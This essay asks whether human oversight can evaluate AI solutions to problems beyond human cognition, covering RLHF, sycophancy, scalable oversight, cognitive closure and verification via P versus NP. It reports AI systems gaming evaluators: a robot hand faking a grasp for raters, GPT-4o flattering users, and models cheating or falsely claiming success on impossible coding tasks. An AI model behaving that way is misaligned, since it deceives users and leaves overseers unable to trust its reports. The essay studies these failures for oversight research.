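# Problems Beyond Human Cognitive Capacity and Whether Human Oversight Can Evaluate Them

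## What human oversight is and what it is asked to judge

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people judge what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and developers depend on it both during training and after release. Overseers usually know the subject, so a doctor, for example, can catch a bad diagnosis. But AI systems now also work on problems that no person has solved, and it is much less clear who would catch a mistake in that work. Some argue that nobody would, and that oversight cannot extend beyond human understanding. Whether they are right depends largely on what "evaluate" means.

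### Overseeing, evaluating and knowing the right answer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. In their hospital example, an AI tool searches head scans for bleeding, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches whether the tool gets worse over time. To intervene, they write, an overseer needs control over the system and enough understanding to recognise when to use that control. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the requirements into four. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to carry out that action (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). Problems beyond human cognition particularly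 threaten epistemic access, because an overseer who meets the other three conditions may still not know when to intervene.

Evaluation is deciding whether an output is correct, good or safe, as distinct from producing it. Ground truth is the right answer, known independently of the judge being tested. A hospital that wants to find out how well a radiologist detects bleeding on scans has to learn from surgery or follow-up which patients bled, because a second reading by the same radiologist wouldn't be independent. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), said that researchers who want to measure human judgement need tasks that are real, that are too hard for people to judge unaided, and that have known answers, but that tasks with the first two properties rarely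 have the third. His workaround was to plant a flaw in a real answer, so that the experimenter knows about the flaw and the judge doesn't.

A person may find a solution, understand it, check it or accept it on trust, and people often confuse these. In the case of a company's payroll program, the engineer who wrote it found the solution. A colleague who reads the code and sees why each rule is there understands it. An accountant who works out twenty pay slips by hand and compares them with the program's figures checks it, even if she cannot read code. Most employees accept the number on the slip because they trust the firm. Any of these can happen without the others, and none is foolproof. If the program miscalculates pay for staff on parental leave, the accountant will miss the error unless her twenty slips include one of theirs, and the colleague may miss it even after following every line.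 Checking is evaluation in the strict sense, and understanding often helps with it. People who accept a solution on trust judge the record of whoever supplied it instead of the answer.

### How human judgements enter training

Much human oversight of AI happens during training, before anyone uses the system. Training needs a signal that marks some behaviour as better than other behaviour. In Go, a program can supply this signal by checking who won, but no such program exists for most useful tasks, so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. The second approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

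OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot started with random movements. Every so often, a person watched two short video clips of it and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The software worked out the scoring rule, now usually called a reward model, that best explained these choices. The robot then practised to raise its score, and the cycle repeated with the pairs of clips that the rule ranked with the least certainty. The robot needed around 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, while it went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the scoring rule provided nearly all of its feedback. Language models go through the same procedure, with written answers instead of clips.

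What the robot learned to earn was a good score, and the score predicted what a person would pick after watching a clip. The instructions to raters reproduced in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the research paper on the method, told them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to go only by what they saw. In another of OpenAI's tasks a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it merely looked as if it were grasping. The raters judged the picture correctly and the event wrongly, and training passed their mistake on to the robot. (The researchers fixed this case by drawing lines in the scene that made depth easier to see.)

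Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such a mistake grows. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. In the standard setup the reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it fits the scores so that a larger gap between two answers means a higher probability that raters prefer the better-scoring one. Training then moves the model from its starting behaviour $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

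$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Truth appears nowhere in the formula except through $r$, which comes from the raters.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong but agreeable one 20% of the time, and that raters who see both choose the agreeable one in 60% of comparisons. With the most common type of reward model, training on these preferences multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $1.5^{\beta}$. Its share rises from 20% to about 65% at $\beta = 5$ and to about 94% at $\beta = 10$. If the raters instead choose the right answer 60% of the time, they still err in four comparisons out of ten, but the wrong answer's share falls to about 3% at $\beta = 5$. Careless raters therefore harm training much less than raters who lean the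 wrong way. Shapira and his co-authors prove that, in general, training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. The effect nearly vanishes when the starting model already gives one answer almost every time. They add that if the signal comes from a proof checker or from tests run on code, a tilt towards wrong answers means that someone specified the check badly, whereas if it comes from preferences, the tilt is in the raters.

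Human raters make some predictable errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful to them and that people prefer a fluent wrong answer. The same problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and that the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, partly attributed the change to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

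Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, so in harder work the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. They call a task hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically wrong. Raters then lean the wrong way, and more ratings of the same kind won't help.

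### From too expensive to too difficult

The research literature on this worry began with the problem that careful evaluation takes too much time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to train it on how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has a few hours for every training example. They therefore use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on those. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. In one version it proposes to study, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and learns which quicker signals to trust the rest of the time. In all these cases, a user who inspects the result carefully can judge it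 correctly, but inspection takes too long to do often.

Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", including some involved in setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier and managing the security of a large computer network. Even a patient user can't perform such a task alone, or take in enough of what the system sees to judge how well it is doing. Results such as several years of economic growth or decline may eventually show how well it did, but learning from them is very slow. In practice, developers would then train the system on a related measure that is easier to obtain. For example, they might use users' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society, which a system could raise by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the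 users. The paper proposed building the missing judgement from smaller judgements that people can make. It also mentioned debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, as another route.

The later meaning has largely replaced the earlier one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both this definition and the one from 2016, and says there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production. Its authors also know of no work on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces.

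Leike's 2023 talk gave the best-known picture of this worry. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing somewhere around the point where the first level of difficulty passes the second. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he said the assumption that humans can evaluate what the system is doing "will no longer be ...". Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preferred to speak of supervising hard tasks instead of smart agents, on the grounds that the two are equivalent and tasks are easier to think about. The picture puts doing and judging on a single scale of difficulty, but many tasks are hard to do and easy to judge, as Leike stressed in the 2023 talk. For those tasks, the limit of human evaluation is higher than the picture suggests.

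In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly. He thought people needed help only because the models did so much, not because any of it was fundamentally beyond them. Leike, by then also at Anthropic, agreed in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He called the next stage, when people can no longer understand models' work by reviewing it directly, an unsolved problem, and compared it to improving a system against a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

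AI systems have since become more capable. Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated it. The model also worked largely on its own for more than a week on a genomics project, using data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. AI was writing almost all the research code around Leike by the time of his January essay. The same generation of systems also misreports its work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could tell because they had made the tasks impossible, so any report of success had to be false.

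### The argument in four lines

Put as an argument, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will work on problems beyond human cognition.
2. People cannot evaluate solutions to such problems.
3. Oversight requires evaluation.
4. So human oversight fails there.

Premise 1 combines a prediction about AI with a claim about people. It would be false if everything AI systems took on were within human reach given more time, better notation or more colleagues. The tasks that Christiano and his co-authors listed are beyond a single person, but not necessarily beyond people altogether. The premise would also be false if developers or governments kept AI to problems that people can follow.

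Premise 2 is false if, for even one problem beyond human cognition, people can check a solution they could neither have found nor understood. Leike's example was chess, where a spectator can see who won without understanding why the winning side played as it did. A narrower premise, that people cannot evaluate *some* of these solutions, would survive such a case, but it would support only a correspondingly narrower conclusion. Whether the premise is true also depends a good deal on whether "people" means a person with pencil and paper or a person with a proof checker and an AI assistant.

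Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since oversight means acting on a judgement, but that judgement need not be about the solution. An airline can ground a pilot who fails a simulator test without assessing the flight he was about to make. Similarly, an overseer might judge a system by how it behaves on problems with known answers, or by what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. Hubinger expects judging models by their behaviour to get steadily harder as they grow more capable, but sees no fundamental reason why judging them by their internal workings must. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) likewise separates evaluation that focuses on outputs from evaluation that focuses on the process behind them. If evidence about the process is ever enough to decide whether to stop a system, then oversight does not require evaluating the solution, and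 premise 3 is false in the sense the argument needs. The premise would be true if "evaluation" also covered judgements about the system, but then the conclusion would not follow, because premise 2 is only that people cannot evaluate the solutions.

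## Ways in which a problem can exceed human cognition

Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Most adults can do it in a few minutes with pencil and paper, and a child can do it at once with a phone. So premise 1, that advanced AI will work on problems beyond human cognition, is unclear unless we specify who is trying to solve the problem and what tools they may use. The source of the difficulty also matters, and there are at least six possible sources.

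### Six senses of "beyond human cognition"

Some problems are beyond every possible reasoner. One example is the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. If a program H always gave the correct answer, a programmer could use it to build another program, D. D would read the text of any program and use H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H output "stops", D would run for ever, and if H output "runs for ever", D would stop. Given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist. The proof applies to every AI system that runs on a computer, and to people too unless brains do something that no computer could imitate. It only rules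 out a single method that works for every case, and many individual cases are easy.

Other problems can be solved by a method that would take too long on any computer. Trying every 256-bit encryption key at a billion billion keys a second would take about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years. Finding the key in a practical amount of time would require a shortcut, which the cipher may not have.

A problem may also need concepts that no human can form. Philosophers call this cognitive closure and usually illustrate it with other species. A dog, for example, will never have the concept of an electron. A human example is hard to give, because anyone who could state the missing concept would already have it. The best-known candidate is the question of how brains produce consciousness.

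A problem can simply be too long for one person to understand. Every line of a computer program or formal proof may be simple enough for a schoolchild, but there may be too many for one person to read. At one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, a billion lines would take a reader about 475 years. A thousand readers could divide the lines and finish in about six months, but none of them would have read the whole, and they might all miss an error in how two distant parts fit together.

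A problem may also have too many factors that interact at once. Suppose fertiliser helps a crop only if the farmer also waters it, but this is true only on sandy soil, and the whole pattern reverses in the shade. A farmer deciding whether to buy fertiliser has to consider all four factors together, because the effect of each depends on the others. Most people have to read this description twice, even though it is short and its concepts are familiar.

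Sometimes the necessary knowledge is spread across too many people. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of the discovery of the Higgs boson, which probably no single scientist understands in every detail, although the scientific community does. A longer life and more reading would help one person less here than with a long proof, because some of the specialists' knowledge is skill they have never written down.

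Finally, feedback may come too late or too rarely. The designers of a nuclear waste repository won't be alive to see whether it holds for ten thousand years, and a city may wait centuries for the storm that tests its flood barrier. It is doubtful that this is a limit of cognition. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, count something as cognitive closure only if the obstacle lies in the mind, holds in principle and is complete. They exclude our inability to observe what lies past the edge of the visible universe, because a being with any other mind would be in the same position. Late feedback also fails their test, because it is a shortage of evidence, and so does undecidability, because it is a property of the problem.

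### How much one mind can hold at once

Psychologists have measured how many interacting factors people can handle at once, and the memory limit that probably contributes to this limit. Early work measured memory by counting items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described a span of about seven items and how people get around it by recoding, or packing several items into one. For example, someone who knows the two agencies can remember the six letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two items, FBI and CIA.

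Nelson Cowan tried to measure how much people can hold in working memory when they cannot rehearse or group items. Experimenters can prevent rehearsal by, for example, having people repeat one word aloud while they try to remember a list. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Cowan put the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. The number is still in dispute. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), the psychologist Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan counted only the facts people hold in mind and left out the procedures they apply to them, and that a full count would be closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure gave people enough time to rehearse and group items.

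Working memory may be limited by how many links between items it can hold. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of varying length and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely with one that wasn't on it. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one went. If this is right, the limit matters a great deal for complex problems, which consist largely of relations between parts.

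Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, had already proposed to measure capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can handle instead of the number of items. In statistics, an interaction is a difference between differences. If $y_{11}$ is the yield with both fertiliser and water, $y_{10}$ the yield with fertiliser alone, $y_{01}$ the yield with water alone and $y_{00}$ the yield with neither, the interaction between the two is

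$$(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00}),$$

which is how much more the fertiliser helps when the farmer waters. A three-way interaction compares that quantity on two kinds of soil, so it involves eight yields. A five-way interaction involves 32. Nobody can work out one part of an interaction and then forget it while working on the next, and this makes interactions a good test of how much a person can consider together.

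In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how well people could interpret interactions between two to five variables. The 30 participants were academics used to interpreting such data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary for general readers. Each participant saw graphs of an interaction between made-up variables, completed a written description to match the graphs, and then rated their own confidence. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five the participants did no better than chance. Some said things like "I kept losing information".

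The experiment was small and used one kind of task, which the researchers had deliberately made unfamiliar. It therefore measured how much people can take in when the material is new. Someone with years of experience in a field may treat several variables as one, as a baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Confidence fell along with accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring for oversight, since a judge who notices that she is lost can ask for help. But the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that outside the laboratory an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving out some factors, and so make the wrong decision. An overseer who did this would be judging an easier problem than the one the AI system had solved.

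### Cognitive closure

Bigger memories would raise all these numbers. A more radical claim is that some concepts are closed to people because of the kind of mind they have. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that what gives the mind its abilities also limits them. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long their training, because they lack the concept. Mysteries are relative to a species, so a differently built intelligence might find human mysteries simple.

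This makes it likely that human minds have limits somewhere, but it doesn't identify a question that lies beyond them. The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify one. His paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. He thinks some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brains produce consciousness, because he sees a miracle as the only alternative. People could look for P in two places, their own experience and the brain.

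McGinn argues that people can't discover P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, by introspection, by observing the brain, or by inference from what they observe. Introspection shows a person her pain but never how the pain depends on her neurons. The senses present things in space, and no spatial feature of the brain that anyone can imagine seeing would make it clear why there is consciousness. Scientists do infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but only to explain what they can see. Consciousness doesn't appear among the physical data about the brain, so the best explanation of those data never needs consciousness or P.

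McGinn also argues that people couldn't understand a complete theory of P, even if they could explain human consciousness. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, so people would have to understand that experience to understand the theory. In his view they can't, because a mind can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has.

Colin McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where none could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness. He says greater general intelligence wouldn't be enough, because descendants with larger frontal lobes still couldn't solve the problem if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection, as we do. Jerry Fodor described the position in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books) as saying that people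 are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way".

In *Problems in philosophy* (1993), McGinn proposed a general reason why some problems exceed human cognition. He conjectured that people understand a thing by breaking it into elements that combine according to laws, and that some things, including the self, meaning, free will and knowledge, can't be understood this way.

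### Objections to closure

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn conflates two senses of "understand": having a true theory of something and finding a theory intuitively graspable. Either can happen without the other. Astronomers once intuitively grasped the theory that the sun circles the earth, but it was false. Physicists today predict the behaviour of particles very accurately with quantum mechanics, although Richard Feynman, a leading expert on it, said that nobody understood it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the spinning heads and deep bafflement McGinn describes are evidence that people would find the true theory of consciousness impossible to grasp intuitively, not that they couldn't arrive at it. They claim only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind can understand everything.

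The objection works against McGinn's appeals to bafflement. It works less well against his claim about inference, which concerns whether scientists could ever introduce the concept of P, even if they found it baffling. But that claim assumes that brain researchers start from physical data alone, when in fact they also ask people what they experience during scans. Their data therefore include consciousness, at least at second hand, and a theory has to explain both the reports and the scans.

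Chomsky's own history of physics fits the same distinction. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but his theory of gravity required it. Chomsky writes that later scientists gave up on making the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He takes this as evidence of a limit, and it is one, but scientists kept testing and using the theory despite it. A person who never grasps a theory intuitively can still check whether its predictions come true. People may therefore still be able to evaluate theories under this weaker sort of closure.

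The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn had considered only the brain without tools. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, pointed out that the brains people are born with probably couldn't manage long division, let alone calculus, without something to write on. He argued that anyone trying to find the limits of human thought should therefore look at what people can think with their tools, which he believed McGinn had hardly done. He also found comparisons with monkeys unconvincing, because a monkey doesn't understand even the question about electrons and isn't "even a little bit" baffled by it, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn had suggested that children are often in this position for a while, but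 children grow out of it.

There may be questions that people can't even ask. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, raises the possibility that physical reality involves concepts people are as unaware of as monkeys are of Darwinism. No overseer would give an AI system such a question, so the system would have to come up with it on its own, and people might not notice that it had.

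Boudry and colleagues build on Dennett's point about tools. People can combine writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and each other's abilities with no obvious limit, so they argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no combination, including those not yet invented, would bring people closer to a solution. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have barely changed since then. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach a limit, progress is more likely to slow gradually than to stop abruptly.

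Their demand is a fair answer to anyone who is certain, as McGinn was, but it doesn't show that people can answer every question. The history of science is mostly a record of the questions people managed to answer, and it would look much the same whether the questions they can't answer were few or very many. For oversight, a problem that people can understand only slowly may also be as bad as one they can never understand. If people need fifty years to understand a result that an AI system is going to use next week, they won't be able to evaluate it by understanding it before it is used.

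### Pencil, paper and universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than these critics. According to the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can explain anything that can be explained, and that an AI would be a universal explainer of the same sort. DYEL's *Universal explainers* adds that this requires enough time and the right knowledge. On this view, people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but no mind can create an explanation that another could not, even in principle, understand.

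According to an argument by analogy with computing, no problem that an AI can solve is beyond human cognition. An adding machine can only add, whereas a universal computer can run any program, and a faster one with more memory runs the same programs sooner. Turing modelled his idealised computer on a person who calculates with pencil and paper and follows fixed rules. A person with enough paper can therefore carry out any program, including any AI system, and reach any answer that the system can reach.

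A person could in principle do a language model's computation by hand, but this means very little in practice. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (a number fixed in training) for each word or piece of a word that it produces. With 100 billion parameters, that is 200 billion operations a word. A person who did one operation a minute, day and night, would need about 380,000 years to produce the first word. If all eight billion people split the work evenly, they could produce a word every 25 minutes and a thousand-word answer in about 17 days, provided that passing the numbers around took no time and nobody made a mistake. At one mistake per million operations, they would make 200,000 mistakes in every word.

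Suppose someone did have the time. She would get the system's answer without learning what it meant. The LessWrong post compares this to a child in kindergarten who could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic with no idea why he was doing any of it, and who might not notice if he forgot them. And since the calculation by hand copies the program exactly, it copies the program's errors as well. If the system has been trained to give wrong but agreeable answers, the person with the pencil will give them too. The universality of computation therefore does nothing for evaluation, which needs some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

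Deutsch's claim is about explanation, and here the analogy with a universal computer is weaker, because the computer is given its program but an explainer has to find the explanation first. One reply to the LessWrong post argues that limits of quantity become limits of kind, because finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain at all, and that this is true of an AI too, though its limit may be higher. Chomsky objects that infinite isn't the same as limitless, since English contains infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. His point also answers Dennett's suggestion that people who can understand every sentence of a language can understand the ones that state the solutions, because the solutions might not be expressible in that language.

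On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether people who fail at simple tasks refute the theory. Deutsch agreed that brain damage can make some tasks impossible. But if 24% of the population fail at something, he said, the cause is "definitely" software, meaning that they lack knowledge they could acquire. He may be right about many of them, but if every common failure is put down to missing knowledge, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory. Boudry and colleagues, who use the same comparison with computers, put it forward only as a possibility.

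### What tools have changed, and what would stop an AI too

The table crosses the six senses with the two other distinctions, between one person and many and between bare minds and minds with tools.

| What makes the problem hard | One person, bare mind | One person, with tools | Many people, talking only | Many people, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoner can solve it | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
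| It needs concepts people can't form | Out of reach | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Too many steps to read | Out of reach | A computer can go through them | They can share the steps out | Both |
| Too many interacting factors | About four | A computer can calculate the result | Little gain | A computer can calculate the result |
| Knowledge spread too widely | Out of reach | Whatever others have recorded | Some, by asking each other | Much of it |
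| Feedback too late or too rare | Rough guesses | Simulations, as good as their assumptions | Some memory across generations | Long records and simulations |

Tools have helped most with length and interaction. A spreadsheet can add and subtract the 32 yields of a five-way interaction at once, and Boudry and his co-authors note that no scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers. In both cases people get a result, but they may not understand it as well as they could a four-variable problem. Extra people help much more with length than with interaction, because a group can divide up a long text but can't divide up an interaction without losing what it is trying to understand.

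Whether premise 1 is true depends largely on whether AI itself counts as a tool. If it does, then people with tools can solve anything an AI system can solve, and the premise is false by definition. But an overseer would still have to decide whether to believe the AI system. A calculator extends what she can work out because she has good independent reasons to trust it. If she relied on the AI system in the same way, she would be assuming it is trustworthy, which is what she is trying to judge.

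Some of the six obstacles would stop an AI as well. No AI will produce a general solution to the halting problem for people to judge, though one may settle single cases or wrongly claim to have a general method. An AI also has to wait for the storm that tests the flood barrier. It may learn more than people do from old records and run better simulations, but where the evidence doesn't exist yet, both the AI and its overseer are guessing. When knowledge is scattered among people, an AI can read far more than any person and still not know what a machinist has never told anyone. Rees suggests that brains and machines may never know everything about themselves.

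Closure is harder to assess. McGinn thought the problem of consciousness might be soluble for a mind that formed all its concepts independently of perception and introspection, somewhat as people form the concepts of mathematics. Present AI systems may not be such minds, since they learn largely from what people have written and recorded. They might inherit human blind spots, or find regularities in the records for which people have no concept. If they found such regularities, they would be able to solve some problems that people can't follow. But nobody has yet shown a case where the concept was permanently closed to people and not just new to them.

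Length and interaction support premise 1 much more strongly. Computers already have an enormous advantage over an unaided human mind on both, which comes from more memory and speed and requires no concepts that humans can't think. Ordinary tools have also helped people most with these two obstacles, and an overseer can use those tools to check an answer as well as to look for one.

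## When checking a solution is easier than finding one

A person can find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,927 by dividing 1,927 by each prime number in turn. The first twelve primes, from 2 to 37, all leave a remainder. The thirteenth, 41, goes in exactly 47 times. Someone who already has the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 41 × 47, without knowing how anyone found the two numbers or trusting whoever supplied them.

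The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difficulty. Trial division would need at least $10^{995}$ attempts, and even the much better methods mathematicians have come nowhere near factoring a number of this size on an ordinary computer. Yet a person could check the factors with pencil and paper. School multiplication would take a million single-digit products, which is about ten weeks of eight-hour days at two seconds per product, plus time for the additions.

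Premise 2, that people cannot evaluate solutions to problems beyond human cognition, is therefore false for at least one problem that has too many steps for people to solve. How often it is false depends on how many other problems have a similar check.

### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. They call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a fast method confirm the answer. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a fast checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

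$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } c \text{ with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,c) \text{ accept.}$$

The certificate $c$ has to be short, and if the answer is "no", nothing will pass the check. The definition does not limit how hard $c$ is to find.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a manager at Meta who wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users. Tens of thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning, are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

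Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P was still unknown in early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the answer, discusses announced solutions to two of its other prize problems in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but none to this one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. Experts disagree much more about when a proof will come. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", whereas Aaronson, quoted by Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, feels one is "not far".

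Two results that AI systems found in the autumn of 2026 lowered Aaronson's figure from 97% to 95%. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ attempts. According to the exponential time hypothesis, any method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, and Anthropic followed with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial, and the discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer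 than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

The other result brought him back up to 96%. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. They showed that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign turned into a plus. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so the proof doesn't settle P versus NP.

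Whether P equals NP matters less for oversight than it might seem. If they are equal and there is a practical method for solving NP problems, solutions become easy to find and remain easy to check. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP are hard to solve in the worst case as inputs grow, but Fortnow points out that existing solvers may still do well on the problems people care about. He also notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a fast method for NP would find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. A formal proof is also a certificate, since a proof checker can test every step. AI systems now find many such proofs without a general method for solving NP problems.

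Some of the proofs are short enough for people to check. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had troubled the study of prime numbers for decades, do not exist. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the original proof was eight pages long. One mathematician wrote a 19-page explanation of it, another shortened the proof to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford then cut it to five, which an expert could check in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. That overstates the result, because P versus NP is about how the work grows over infinitely many inputs, and one theorem is very little evidence about that. The case does show that experts can check an answer their whole field had failed to find.

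### Where short certificates run out

Suppose a delivery driver has to visit ten cities and return to the start, and an AI system proposes a route of 890 km. The driver can confirm that a route under 900 km exists by adding up ten distances, but confirming that no route is shorter than 890 km is much harder. There are $9!/2 = 181{,}440$ different tours, since the starting point and the direction make no difference, and the obvious way to be sure is to measure them all. With 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ tours, and a computer measuring a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to check them.

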